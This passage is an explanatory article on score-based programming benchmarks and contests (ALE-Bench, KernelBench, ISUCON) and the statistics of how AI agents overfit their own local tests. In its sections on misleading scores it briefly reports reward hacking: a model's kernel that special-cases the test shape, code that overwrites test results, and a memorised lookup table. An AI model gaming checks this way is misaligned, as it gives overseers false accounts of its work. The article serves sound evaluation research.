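# Local test harnesses, overfitting and scorer exploitation by AI agents in score-based programming tasks

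## What score-based programming tasks are and how they are judged

A score-based programming task awards points for how good or how fast a program's results are, with no score at which the work is complete. In most programming tests, by contrast, the problem has an intended answer and a submission passes or fails. Score-based tasks arise where an exact answer would take far too long to compute, as in routing deliveries or scheduling crews, and where the goal is speed. They suit AI agents well because an agent can write, run and rewrite a solution for hours or days while the score improves. An agent is a language model inside a *scaffold*, the surrounding program that gives the model tools, memory and a search procedure. How much a higher score means depends on which inputs the program ran on and whose code computed the score.

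### A delivery problem with no known best answer

The AtCoder Heuristic Contest (AHC) is one of the largest sources of such tasks. The Japanese company AtCoder holds it 10 to 18 times a year, each time with a new problem and around 1,000 entrants. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) reprints in full one AHC problem, AHC006 from November 2021.

A delivery man starts at an office in the centre of a square map, 800 units on a side, and has 1,000 orders to choose from. Each order pairs a restaurant with a destination. He must pick exactly 50 orders, visit each chosen restaurant before its destination, and return to the office. He can carry any number of meals at once. The travel time between two points equals the horizontal plus the vertical distance, and T is the total time for the route.

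One list of 1,000 orders is a *case*, meaning one input on which the judges run and score a program. For each case the program has two seconds to print its 50 orders and its route, and it earns

score = round(10⁸ / (1000 + T)).

A route of length 5,000 scores 16,667 points, and shortening it by 100 adds 282. Shortening a route of length 10,000 by the same amount adds only 83, so cases whose orders happen to allow short routes count more toward the total, which is summed over 100 cases. A submission that fails on any case, such as by crashing or printing an illegal route, scores zero overall.

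Nobody knows the shortest possible route for such a case. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* puts the number of possible combinations at roughly 10²⁰⁰, far too many to check exhaustively. Contestants write programs that search for good routes, often by simulated annealing. The program starts from some route and tries small random changes. It keeps those that improve the route and, mostly early on, a few that worsen it, so as not to get stuck. It typically searches until its two seconds run out. On a slightly faster machine it tries more changes and may return a better route, and with different random numbers it returns a different one. Its score therefore varies somewhat between runs, even on the same cases.

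### What contestants hold and what the server keeps

The AHC006 statement describes how its cases are generated. All four coordinates of an order are drawn uniformly from 0 to 800, and drawn again whenever the restaurant and destination are less than 100 apart. AtCoder also gives contestants a *case generator*, a program that follows this procedure. It takes a *seed*, a number that fixes the random draws, so the same seed always produces the same case. AtCoder also provides a *visualizer*, which draws what a program did on a case. For AHC006, it draws the route on a map.

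The remaining piece is the *scorer*, which checks a program's output and computes its points. Contestants usually cannot read the official scorer, but Imajuku and colleagues point out that the visualizer's source code, which contestants typically get, reproduces much of it. A contestant or an agent can therefore combine the generator, a scorer, the visualizer and a few scripts into a *local test harness* and run as many test cases as time allows. AtCoder makes the official cases with the same generator, so locally generated cases follow the same distribution, and only the official cases themselves stay secret.

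AtCoder's server runs each submission on 50 to 300 secret cases and immediately reports a provisional score. Contestants never see the inputs, but they can change the program, resubmit it and see how the score changes. *Visible tests* are all the cases or scores that someone can use while working, including this provisional score. *Hidden tests* are cases that decide the final result and that the contestant never sees. The two overlap in a short AHC contest, which lasts about four hours, because the small set of cases that supplies the feedback also decides the ranking. AHC006 worked this way and counted each contestant's best total.

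In long contests, which run for one or two weeks, AtCoder determines the ranking with a *system test*, run after the deadline on a larger set of new cases. The AHC025 rules excluded the cases used for provisional scoring from the system test and required contestants to wait at least 30 minutes between submissions.

The World Tour Finals, AtCoder's annual championship in Tokyo, follow the same pattern. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, finalists worked on one problem over two days, with an overnight pause, and had to wait at least five minutes between submissions. The displayed ranking was provisional. The system test came afterwards and used more inputs, none from the provisional set. It covered only each finalist's last submission that compiled, even if that submission failed on the test cases.

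The waiting time between submissions limits how much contestants can learn from the provisional score, but it doesn't limit tests on their own machines. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* set the same five-minute wait for its ten-hour contest, which allowed about 120 submissions.

Even a carefully written local scorer cannot always reproduce the official result. In some contests, a contestant's total depends on what everyone else submitted. AHC016 divided a contestant's score on each case by the best score any participant reached on it, and AHC025 used the contestant's rank on each case. Someone working alone can compute the raw scores but not these relative ones. Running times can also differ. After AHC003, AtCoder found that some submissions ran slightly slower in the system test than in the provisional test, which pushed several over the time limit, and it judged those again.

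### ALE-Bench: past contests as a test for AI

Sakana AI, a Japanese AI company, built ALE-Bench with AtCoder from 40 AHC problems used in contests up to April 2025. Each problem comes with its statement, a scorer, visualizers and the original human leaderboard. A lite version has 10 of the problems. An agent works on a problem in a *session*, with a timer set to the length of the original contest. It can read the statement, run programs in a sandbox that imitates AtCoder's machines, visualize the results, and generate new test cases from seeds it chooses.

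*Public evaluation* runs a program on a fixed set of 50 cases, or five in the lite version, and returns the score, output, running time and memory use for each. The agent can repeat it as often as time allows. *Private evaluation* can be run only once and ends the session. In the full version it uses the cases that decided the original contest, typically hundreds for a short contest and thousands for a long one. The total score determines the agent's rank among the human contestants. Imajuku and colleagues convert this rank into a "performance" figure, usually between 0 and 3,500, that can be compared across problems.

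For short contests, ALE-Bench is stricter than the original. Entrants in AHC006 could submit repeatedly against the 100 cases that settled the ranking, but an ALE-Bench agent gets only one attempt at them. It also has no live leaderboard, which human contestants can sometimes use to guess what approach a rival has found. The agent therefore has to choose its final program using only its own tests.

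### Making GPU kernels faster

Another common score-based task in machine learning is writing fast GPU kernels. A GPU is a chip that does many calculations in parallel, and a *kernel* is a small program that runs on it. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and use, but writing them by hand takes rare expertise. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 tasks of this kind. In each, a language model receives working code written with PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and must write a faster replacement that computes the same thing. A hundred tasks cover single operations such as matrix multiplication, another hundred cover short sequences of operations, and 50 cover whole neural networks.

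Scoring has two parts. The scorer first runs the original and the replacement on five sets of random inputs and compares the outputs. It then times both over repeated trials, and the *speedup* is the original's time divided by the replacement's. To rank models over N tasks, Ouyang and colleagues use

fast_p = (number of tasks with a correct kernel and a speedup above p) / N.

At p = 0 this is the share of tasks on which the model wrote a correct kernel, and at p = 1 the kernel must also beat PyTorch.

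AHC006 gives a delivery program a fixed two seconds and scores the quality of its route, while KernelBench scores a kernel on its speed, provided its output matches a known output within a small numerical tolerance. The timing measurement is therefore part of KernelBench's scorer and a possible weak point. Each AHC case is a new puzzle, whereas a KernelBench task fixes the size and shape of the inputs and varies only the numbers in them. The task text includes the code that generates these numbers, which in the standard tests come from a narrow range, 0 to 1. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added a hidden test suite that runs each kernel on the original inputs and again with the numbers tripled, divided by 100 and multiplied by −1.

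### How strong the agents are

Imajuku and colleagues tested the models of spring 2025 on ALE-Bench and found that the best performed at the level of human novices to intermediates. An OpenAI model soon exceeded that level in competition, coming second in the heuristic division of the 2025 finals after leading for most of the ten hours. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, narrowly beat it. He announced his win with a caution about the format, that "those are provisional results" (PC Gamer, 2025).

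In December 2025, ALE-Agent, which Sakana AI had developed alongside the benchmark, won AHC058, a four-hour contest with 804 human participants. The total cost was about $1,300. According to Sakana AI, the agent submitted nothing for the first two hours, then went straight to the top of the provisional standings. It had chosen what to submit by testing locally. Across all the contests it had entered, however, its results corresponded to 66th place among active users.

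The 2026 finals were less close. OpenAI's system won the heuristic division even though the organisers had picked a problem meant to favour humans, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Dębiak guessed that humans would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, but warned that the number is hard to estimate. The next day OpenAI also won the algorithm division, where problems have exact answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system in that division had no internet access and was a model in a small scaffold for spending more computing power on each problem.

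Results on kernels are more modest. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models in May 2026, and none wrote kernels that were faster on average than PyTorch when PyTorch used an acceleration setting built into recent chips. But each model answered a single prompt five times without testing or revising its answers, so the result is weak evidence about agents that refine one kernel for days.

### Three ways a visible score can mislead

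An agent that tests its own programs can end up with a number that is too good in three quite different ways.

*Lucky selection* can happen even when no program is flawed. Some programs happen to suit the test cases, so an agent that keeps the top scorer out of many will tend to keep a lucky one. In the ALE-Bench experiments, ALE-Agent produced around 1,000 programs per problem and ranked them on the same 50 cases, so part of the winner's lead may have been chance. Human contestants face this difficulty too. In AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists*, the finalist nikaj reported enjoying problems with low variance, "since they make testing faster". When scores vary little from case to case, a few cases are enough to tell a better program from a worse one.

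*Fitting the visible cases* means that the program relies on a peculiarity of those cases. Zhang and colleagues found an example in a task on ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked for the test's input shape and returned the input unchanged. It passed the correctness check because the test inputs were never negative, and its reported speedup was 374 times.

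*Scorer exploitation* means raising the reported score through a weakness in the scoring or timing, without improving the solution. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a pass/fail benchmark of software repairs, whose evaluator accepts test results that the submitted code can overwrite. Exploitation is called *tampering* when an agent alters the scoring code, the clock or the data they rely on.

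Lucky selection and fitting the visible cases are both forms of *overfitting*, improvement on the visible tests that does not carry over to the hidden ones. The usual measure is the *visible-hidden gap*. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, compute it for 30 large programming tasks as

Δ = s_val − s_test,

where s_val is the share of visible tests a program passes and s_test the share of hidden ones. In one of their runs an agent asked for a compiler produced a 2,900-line lookup table of memorised test inputs. Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap" and treat any positive value as reward hacking, which takes in honest programs whose parts fail to work together. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* uses "reward hacking" for the overwritten test results in SWE-bench. Rates published under that name can therefore count very different behaviour. For point scores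 like those of AHC006 the gap needs a further allowance, because one set of cases may simply permit shorter routes than another, and a blameless program will then show a gap in one direction or the other.

Fresh cases can expose a submission that won by luck, because its score tends to drop on other seeds, but they miss some other problems. The ReLU kernel would pass on any number of new inputs drawn between 0 and 1, and fails only when the range changes, as it does when Zhang and colleagues reverse the sign of the inputs. A submission that overwrites its own test results also passes on hidden cases if the official scorer has the same vulnerability.

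## How agents build and use their own test tools

An agent working on a score-based task spends most of its time repeatedly changing the program, running the new version on a set of cases, comparing the scores with the old ones and keeping the better version. Because the agent uses the same test tools for every comparison, a small fault in them can misdirect days of work.

### The loop, step by step

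ALE-Bench gives an agent the problem statement and the time and memory limits, and specifies whether a higher or lower score is better. The agent then needs test cases, a way to score answers and a script to run the tests. AtCoder supplies most of these for its own contests, but on other tasks an agent often has to write them from the problem statement.

| Tool | Takes in | Returns |
|---|---|---|
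| Case generator | a seed and, on some problems, optional settings | a case (for AHC006, 1,000 lines of four whole numbers) |
| Candidate program | a case | an answer (for AHC006, 50 orders and a route) |
| Scorer | the case and the answer | a verdict on whether the answer is legal, and a score |
| Run script | a program and a list of seeds | verdict, score, running time and memory use for each case |
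| Visualizer | the case and the answer | a picture, or an animation in a web browser |

The run script in ALE-Bench compiles the program, runs it in the sandbox and gives separate verdicts for crashes, timeouts and badly formatted answers. It also returns anything the program prints to standard error, so an agent can have the program print, for example, how many route changes it tried in its two seconds.

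Running 1,000 cases one at a time, at two seconds each, takes more than half an hour, so the script runs several at once on separate processor cores. With 13 running at once, Imajuku and colleagues could test a program on 50 cases in about 10 seconds.

A good script logs the score of every case as well as the total. A change that adds 300 points on each of 40 cases and loses 200 on each of the other 60 leaves the total unchanged, but the idea behind it may be useful. The agent can look for what the 40 cases have in common and apply the change only there. Comparing each score with the best that any earlier version reached on the same seed helps to find weak cases, since a low score alone may only mean that the case is hard. The agent can then open the weak cases in the visualizer or compute statistics such as the longest stretch of the route without a delivery.

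After that, the agent edits the program and reruns it on the same seeds, using enough seeds to tell a gain from noise. If the new version does better, the agent compares later versions against it. When time runs out, the agent submits the best version so far.

### ALE-Agent's search

The 2025 version of ALE-Agent runs this loop as a search tree. Each node holds a program and its results on a fixed set of 50 cases. The agent picks the most promising program it has not yet expanded, based on the share of cases with a legal answer and the score on those cases, then asks the language model for 30 different revisions at once.

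For each revision, the model receives the program, its score on every case, the best program so far and a randomly chosen hint. One hint is about making the program faster, and others are about simulated annealing or beam search, a method that builds a solution step by step while keeping several partial solutions. The model writes a plan and tries to carry it out in three rounds of coding and testing. The best of the three versions becomes a new node.

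Asking for 30 revisions at once makes sense because a model may take several minutes to answer, far longer than a test takes. Still, testing 1,000 programs one after another, at 10 seconds each, would take nearly three of the contest's four hours.

Imajuku and colleagues measured what these features add, using Gemini 2.5 Pro on the ten problems of the lite version. A plain agent that revised one program at a time reached an average performance of 1,167. Hints and three-round coding raised this to 1,264, and the 30-way search raised it to 1,879. But the 30-way search cost about $100 per problem instead of $11, so much of its advantage may come simply from making more attempts. Imajuku and colleagues ran each version only once.

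In live contests, an early version of the agent came 154th in AHC046. It checked every five minutes whether it had found a better program and submitted only if it had. Sakana AI reports that the agent finished 21st in AHC047 in May 2025.

By the time it won AHC058 in December 2025, the agent was using two language models. Contestants had to write a program that planned 500 steps of buying and upgrading machines that produce apples and machines that build those machines. According to Sakana AI, the agent made 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro over four hours, or about 20 a minute. Model fees were about $1,000 of the $1,300 total cost, roughly 21 cents a call.

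The agent had also gained a memory of earlier results. It wrote several programs at once, tested them, summarised the results as general lessons and gave these to the models for the next batch. One lesson compared the problem to investing with compound interest, and another was that the opening strategy strongly affected the result. The winning program built a rough plan with simple rules and refined it by simulated annealing, using some unusual moves that removed and rebuilt large parts of the plan.

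Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected language models to struggle with it, because a good rule-based solution needs insight gained from experiments. Nochide found no sign of that insight in the agent's logs. The agent had tried a vast number of variations and found an annealing method that Nochide had not anticipated.

Sakana AI thinks the lessons carried from batch to batch played an important role, along with the number of calls and the built-in expert hints, but it has not established how much each contributed. The 2025 experiments don't establish this either. The version with the 30-way search left out the summary of past attempts, out of concern that it would make the programs too similar.

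### AtCoder's rules on test-and-improve loops

ALE-Agent entered these contests with AtCoder's special permission. AtCoder has barred ordinary contestants from running such a loop since June 2025. It had seen research showing that generating many programs and selecting among them was powerful in short contests. AtCoder's *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC* (2025) presented the rules, which applied from AHC049 onward, as a preventive measure.

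In its full rules, AtCoder (2025) restricted the use of generative AI to select solutions automatically. Contestants could ask a chatbot for ideas or have it write code. They could also use a coding agent such as Claude Code, unless it internally ran test cases and generated or selected among several candidates. Automatic tuning of a program's parameters was still allowed if it didn't involve generative AI. One concern was that contestants who could pay for more attempts would have an advantage.

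Within about a year, this rule had become hard to follow. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) reports that some chat services, given only an ordinary prompt, would write a program, test it and improve it based on the results. A contestant could therefore break the rule without knowing it. AtCoder first planned to ban generative AI in short contests and to allow standard chat services, including those that run tests, in long ones. On 30 July 2026 it withdrew the plan for long contests and began consulting on two divisions, one for humans only and one for humans with AI.

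AtCoder's ban on generative AI in short contests took effect with AHC070 on 29 August. *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) still allows certain code-completion features, and contestants may use a fixed prompt to have a model translate the problem statement or AtCoder's own tools. They may not use a chatbot to debug, test or analyse scores. For long contests, AtCoder still plans the two divisions. It is also considering an official AI service with a fixed credit limit, which would stop richer contestants from buying more attempts.

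### The ISUCON 2026 web-tuning contest

The organisers of ISUCON, a Japanese contest in speeding up web services, took the opposite course and allowed any use of AI. Teams receive a deliberately slow service and have eight hours to improve it. In October 2026 it was a photo-sharing network on four servers in three regions, with a delay of 100 milliseconds on traffic between regions. The official scorer simulated a minute of user activity and computed

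score = Σ (completed actions × points per action × regional multiplier).

The multiplier was 1 for Asia and 1.5 for Europe and America. Teams could start the official scorer themselves during the contest, so they did not need to imitate it. whywaita (2026) reports in *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評* that they ran it 37,568 times, about 57 times for each team that completed a run.

whywaita was one of the problem's authors. They expected agents to fix ordinary coding faults almost instantly, so they placed much of the difficulty outside the source code, in network delays, server logs and a history of posts too large for memory. An agent without this information was likely to optimise the wrong thing.

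kawasy, a former chief technology officer of Wantedly, won ISUCON2026 with Claude Code working for all eight hours without intervention. *ISUCON2026をClaude Codeが優勝したらしい* (laiso, 2026) is a second-hand account but draws on the winner's article and interviews. kawasy had spent more than three months preparing the scaffold, trying out combinations of tools on past ISUCON problems and writing new problems for practice. The scaffold ran the model in a loop, gave it a prepared workflow and had another agent audit the work. For debugging, the agent wrote small programs as it needed them instead of relying on prepared scripts. kawasy had also built a stopping tool that used the score history and the remaining time to calculate what further runs were worth, and stopped automatically once a run scored above a threshold.

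laiso considers the months of preparation more important than the unattended final run. In effect, kawasy used past problems as visible tests for the scaffold itself, and the contest then provided a hidden one. That makes the win better evidence than a high score on the practice problems would have been, although it is still a single contest.

The runner-up, ichyo (2026), also used Claude Code but watched it work and asked questions, according to *ISUCON2026 準優勝 参加記*. Some questions, such as why one server was idle, led to the next improvement. Early in the day, ichyo's setup gained a command that started the official scorer without a browser. One sub-agent, a helper with a separate task, read the original program and described its outward behaviour in about 1,000 lines. Another designed a new program from only that description and the contest manual, so that the inefficient original would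 not influence the design. The agents also built a tool that sent identical requests to the old and new programs and compared the responses. The score rose from 3,628 in the first hour to 285,574 by half past one, and finished at 475,546.

Agents that share servers can spoil each other's tests. *ISUCON 2026 リアクティブ二子玉川～♪ ブログ #ISUCON* (ikura-hamu, 2026) describes a team on which three people ran agents separately, partly because an agent left to itself could keep pursuing small gains and miss larger ones. Their deployments sometimes collided, so the agents reserved the servers by posting on the chat service Discord and read each other's messages before deploying.

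### Two weeks on a Sokoban solver

*Introducing the World's Strongest Sokoban Solver* (Healey, 2026) describes a longer project outside any contest. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto goals but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Andrew Healey wanted a program that solves as many levels as possible, as fast as possible. He ran one Claude Code session for 14 days, with about 430 sub-agents, and wrote no code by hand. The model usage would have cost about $3,500 at ordinary rates, and the experiments and benchmark runs took 15,000 processor-core hours on rented machines.

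Healey set the test procedure before the work began. Each experiment tested a single idea, and the current best solver stayed unchanged until a new version beat it on separate sets of levels. A *verifier* replayed each solution move by move on the original level. The rules forbade agents to edit the verifier, hardcode solutions, or read the code of rival solvers. Healey reports no signs of cheating.

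A second check tested the solver's *pruning rules*, which save time by discarding positions that seem unsolvable. A faulty rule also discards solvable positions, so the solver gets faster but can no longer solve some levels. The verifier cannot catch this fault because the solver still never prints a wrong solution. Healey therefore replayed 2,632 known solutions through every new rule and rejected any rule that discarded a position in one of them. This caught two faulty rules.

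If errors are independent, a rule that wrongly cuts a share p of such solutions passes this check with probability (1 − p)²⁶³². For p = 0.1% that is about 7%, so the check usually catches a rule that wrongly cuts even one solution in a thousand. It is weaker evidence for the hardest levels, because all the known solutions come from levels that someone had already solved, and a rule might fail mainly on the unsolved ones.

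Healey's solver, Soksolv, beat the leading rival, Festival, by 10 levels on a suite of 3,272 and by 18 on a suite of 10,043, with ten minutes per level. It also solved 24 levels that no program had solved before. Healey ran Festival on the same hardware but used published results for the other rivals. As Soksolv improved, he had widened the pool of levels used to measure progress until it included both suites, so the levels behind the headline result had also guided the work. The solutions are real, since the verifier replayed them, but a lead of 0.2% to 0.3% could easily change on levels that neither solver's author had used.

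### Do self-written tests and visualizers help?

Running a program and reading its scores clearly helps. Imajuku and colleagues let models revise their programs for four hours, with scores from 50 cases after every attempt, and average performance rose by more than 400 points over a single working answer. For OpenAI's o4-mini, it rose from 841 to 1,520. But ALE-Bench supplied those cases, and the longer runs also allowed around 100 attempts, so the comparison doesn't show whether tests that agents write for themselves add anything.

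The tests that agents write while fixing bugs seem to add little. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) examines six models on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked part of SWE-bench. Each model wrote tests about as often on the tasks it failed as on those it solved. GPT-5.2 wrote almost no tests and performed about as well as the top agents. Agents used most of their tests to look inside the program, printing values far more often than checking them against an expected result. When the researchers changed the prompts of four agents to make them write more or fewer tests, success rates did not change significantly.

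This finding may not carry over to score-based tasks. A programmer can often tell from the code that a bug is gone, but it is much harder to tell which of two annealing programs finds shorter routes on average, so an agent has to measure. The study applies more directly to tests for plain errors, such as a crash on an unusual input, which an agent in either kind of task might find by reading the code carefully.

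Evidence on visualizers is older and weaker. In their 2025 experiments, Imajuku and colleagues gave visualizer access to OpenHands, a general-purpose scaffold with a web browser. To see a picture, the agent had to find the right fields on a web page and paste in the test case and the program's output. On the ten lite problems, o4-mini did worse with OpenHands than in a simple loop that returned only text, averaging 859 against 1,411. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did worse, averaging 903 against 1,198.

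The visualizer was probably not the reason. OpenHands often stopped long before the four hours were up and spent less than a third as much per problem with either model. Nobody ran OpenHands without the visualizer, however. Imajuku (2025) said in a talk that August, *W&B Meetup #24 in Tokyo*, that models could solve well-specified problems without pictures, whereas humans use the visualizer to help them understand, and that models were poor at reading images of grids. Those models are now more than a year old.

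### Where a local harness goes wrong

A *generator mismatch* arises when local cases follow a different distribution from the official ones. Suppose that in a variant of AHC006 the number of orders to deliver, n, varies from case to case, and the statement draws it uniformly from 1 to 100. An agent sets its generator to small cases while debugging, with n from 1 to 40, and forgets to change it back. It is choosing between program A, which searches very thoroughly but runs short of time on large cases, and program B, which searches more coarsely. Suppose their scores are

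A(n) = 1000 − 4n and B(n) = 920 − 2n.

A leads by 80 − 2n, so it wins below n = 40 and loses above. The average n is 20.5 in the agent's cases and 50.5 in the official ones:

| Cases | Average score of A | Average score of B | Better program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, n from 1 to 40 | 918 | 879 | A, by 39 |
| Official, n from 1 to 100 | 798 | 819 | B, by 21 |

The agent keeps A and discards the program that would have won. With 50 local cases, the random error in A's 39-point lead is only about 3 points, so the lead already looks reliable, and running 5,000 cases would only make the agent surer of the wrong choice. A few official examples would probably expose the mistake, because the chance that five official cases all have n of 40 or less is 0.4⁵, or about 1%.

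Leaving out a rule can do similar damage. If an agent's generator for AHC006 omitted the minimum distance between restaurant and destination, nearly 30 of the 1,000 orders in each case would be shorter than the rules allow. A program that looks for deliveries that add little distance would pick many of them, so its local scores would depend partly on orders that never occur in the official cases.

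An agent may also accidentally drop a check when it rewrites a scorer to make it faster or to translate it into another programming language. If a local scorer for AHC006 doesn't count the orders, a program that delivers only 49 of the required 50 will often find a shorter route and score higher locally, although its official score is zero. An agent that tries thousands of versions and keeps the one with the highest local score is quite likely to find a gap like this, even if it isn't looking for one.

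Even a direct comparison with the original program can miss illegal behaviour. The tool that ichyo's agents built confirmed that the old and new web services gave the same answers about the initial data. The new service still failed its first official run because it showed users posts they should not have been able to see. Under real traffic, new images had clogged the link between regions, and servers that had fallen behind were returning old data. A later speed-up also failed. The official scorer logged in an Asian user and immediately sent a request to a European server, which was supposed to return a "wrong region" error. The server had not yet received the login data, so it returned "not logged in" instead.

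Running tests in parallel can distort the scores of programs that search until their time is up. If 26 programs share 13 cores, each gets about half the processor time and tries about half as many changes in its two seconds, so its score falls even though its code has not changed. An agent that tests one version on a busy machine and the next on a quiet one may attribute the difference to its latest edit. Imajuku and colleagues advise running no more cases at once than the machine has physical cores. In their own experiments, they ran at most 52 programs at once on 64 cores.

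Programs set to stop just before the time limit can exceed it even on a machine with little else running. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote programs that used 1.98 of their 2 seconds. They passed the local tests, but small variations in speed pushed a few cases over the limit in the final evaluation, and the whole submission scored zero. If each case has a 1% chance of running over, a program passes all 50 local cases about 61% of the time but all 200 official cases only about 13% of the time.

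A different processor can change which program is best, so ALE-Bench specifies a processor model for official results, or one of equivalent performance. At ISUCON, signing one image address took 0.59 milliseconds on the two Asian servers, which were an older type without special instructions for cryptography, and 0.09 milliseconds on the European and American machines. ichyo had assumed that one Asian server could handle all the Asian users. After measuring the difference, ichyo brought in the second server and rewrote the signing code, and the score rose from 92,537 to 204,650 in about half an hour. pirosiki's team learned only after the contest that the servers differed, and finished 36th with 211,213 (pirosiki, 2026, *ISUCON2026に参加して学生2位でした*).

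## Why the best local score is too optimistic

Choosing the program with the best local score favors programs that got lucky on the local tests, so the winner's local score is too high even when the agent's generator, scorer and machine match the official ones exactly. Agents commonly submit the local winner. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes an AtCoder system that does this, and ALE-Agent picks from around 1,000 programs per problem.

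### The error in a local average

A program's *true mean score* is the average it would reach over all the cases the generator can produce. An agent sees only the average over n seeds. If scores on single cases have standard deviation σ, the typical error of that average is its *standard error*:

SE = σ / √n.

Halving the standard error of the average score takes four times as many seeds. If scores have a standard deviation of 10% across cases, 50 seeds give a standard error of 1.4%, which is too large to detect an edit that improves the score by half a percent.

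Most of that variation comes from the cases themselves. An easy map in AHC006 gives every program a short route. If the agent runs programs A and B on the same seeds and averages the differences, this shared part cancels. The variance of the average difference is

Var = (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) / n,

where ρ is the correlation between the two programs' scores, and is zero if they ran on separate seeds. With both standard deviations at 10% and ρ = 0.98, a single paired difference has a standard deviation of only 2%. Over 50 seeds its standard error is 0.28%, against 2% for separate seeds. Without pairing, each program would need 2,500 seeds to reach the same precision.

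Pairing works best when programs are similar, as successive versions usually are. Blum and Hardt (2015) found in *The Ladder* that leading entries in a machine-learning contest were also similar, tending to fail on the same items.

Some noise remains after pairing. Simulated annealing can return different routes on the same case, and a machine may slow down halfway through a batch. Shah and Li (2026) point out in *Holdout Best-of-N* that a disturbance of equal size for every candidate leaves their ranking unchanged. A slowdown partway through a batch can change the ranking because it affects only the programs tested late.

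### Picking the best of a thousand

Now suppose an agent writes k new versions of a program and none is truly better or worse than the original. Each measured gain is pure error, with standard error SE, but the agent keeps the version with the largest. Its expected gain is

false gain = SE × m_k,

where m_k is the expected maximum of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This maximum is about 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 3.24 for 1,000.

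A short argument gives an upper bound. For any t > 0,

exp(t·m_k) ≤ E[exp(t·max Z)] ≤ Σ E[exp(t·Z_i)] = k·exp(t²/2).

The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, and the second because the largest of k positive numbers cannot exceed their sum. Taking logarithms gives m_k ≤ (ln k)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln k), so

m_k ≤ √(2 ln k).

For 1,000 candidates the bound is 3.72, about 15% too high. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) cautions that the bound is a good approximation only for large k. For four candidates it gives 1.67 instead of 1.03.

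If the paired score differences have a standard deviation of 2%, their mean over 50 seeds has a standard error of 0.28%. The best of 1,000 candidates that are all exactly as good as the original will then appear, on average, 3.24 standard errors better, or 0.92%. With 1,000 seeds, this false gain falls to 0.2%.

| Equally good candidates | False gain, 50 seeds | 200 seeds | 1,000 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
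| 10 | 0.44% | 0.22% | 0.10% |
| 100 | 0.71% | 0.35% | 0.16% |
| 1,000 | 0.92% | 0.46% | 0.20% |
| 10,000 | 1.09% | 0.54% | 0.24% |

Statisticians call this effect the *winner's curse*. It grows slowly with the number of versions tried, so an agent that stops at 100 versions instead of 1,000 gives up a lot of search and reduces the bias only modestly.

Usually some candidates really are better. Hu and Tang derive how much of the winner's lead over the batch average is then real. If the candidates' true scores have standard deviation τ, and their errors are independent, the expected real share is

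τ² / (τ² + SE²).

If the standard error is 0.28% and the true scores in a batch differ by about 1%, 93% of the winner's lead is real. Late in a long run, when most edits change the true score by about 0.1%, only 11% of the lead is real. The top scorer is still the best guess in both cases, provided every candidate ran on the same number of seeds.

### When the candidates are variants of one another

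The table assumes that the candidates' errors are independent. In practice, an agent compares many edits of one program with the same original, so their errors are partly shared. If the original happened to do badly on these seeds, every edit looks better, but only the part of the error specific to each edit affects which one wins.

Hu and Tang measured this in experiments where small Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions. The candidate-specific part made up 44% to 60% of the error variance. If that part is half of the variance, the 0.92% false gain is multiplied by √½ and falls to 0.65%. The shared half averages out only if the original was not chosen for its score on those seeds.

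Near-duplicates also reduce the effective number of candidates. If 1,000 versions behave like 100 independent ones, the false gain is 0.71%. The upper bound still holds because its derivation does not assume independence.

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) applies the √(2 ln k) formula to two tools that optimise a language model's instructions. The first tool tested 20 versions on 50 maths problems and reported a gain of 6 points. By the formula, noise alone could produce a gain of about 8, and on new problems the gain was 0.4. The second tool also gained 6 points, against a noise estimate of 3.4, and most of that gain carried over. But in a later run, with a different model answering the questions, the first tool gained nearly 16 points on its selection set and lost 3 on new questions. The formula's noise estimate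 for that tool with the original model was about 8 points. The estimate is rough, and a gain that exceeds it can still disappear on new questions.

Luck is also hard to separate from other causes. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compares two ways of searching for reward formulas to train learning agents, scoring candidates on three seeds per task. On ten fresh seeds, scores fell by 0.10 to 0.18 for the three finalists from CMA-ES, a method that steers new candidates towards earlier successes, but rose for all three from random search. The winner's curse could explain the drops but doesn't predict the rises, and the fresh seeds may have suited different candidates.

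In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents used 10 to 50 development cases to choose between versions of an AI agent. In 19 of 25 runs, the chosen version solved at most one more case than the runner-up, so chance could easily have determined the choice. The average gain was 13.1 points on the development cases but only 1.8 on hidden ones. Specialisation may also explain part of this gap, because in 14 runs the agents had tailored versions to the visible kinds of task.

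### Why reusing the same seeds makes it worse

The calculation above treats the candidates as a fixed list, written before the agent saw any scores. Over a long run, each result shapes the next program, so every program after the first round depends on earlier test results. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why the usual guarantee then fails. A test set gives a fair estimate only for a program chosen independently of it.

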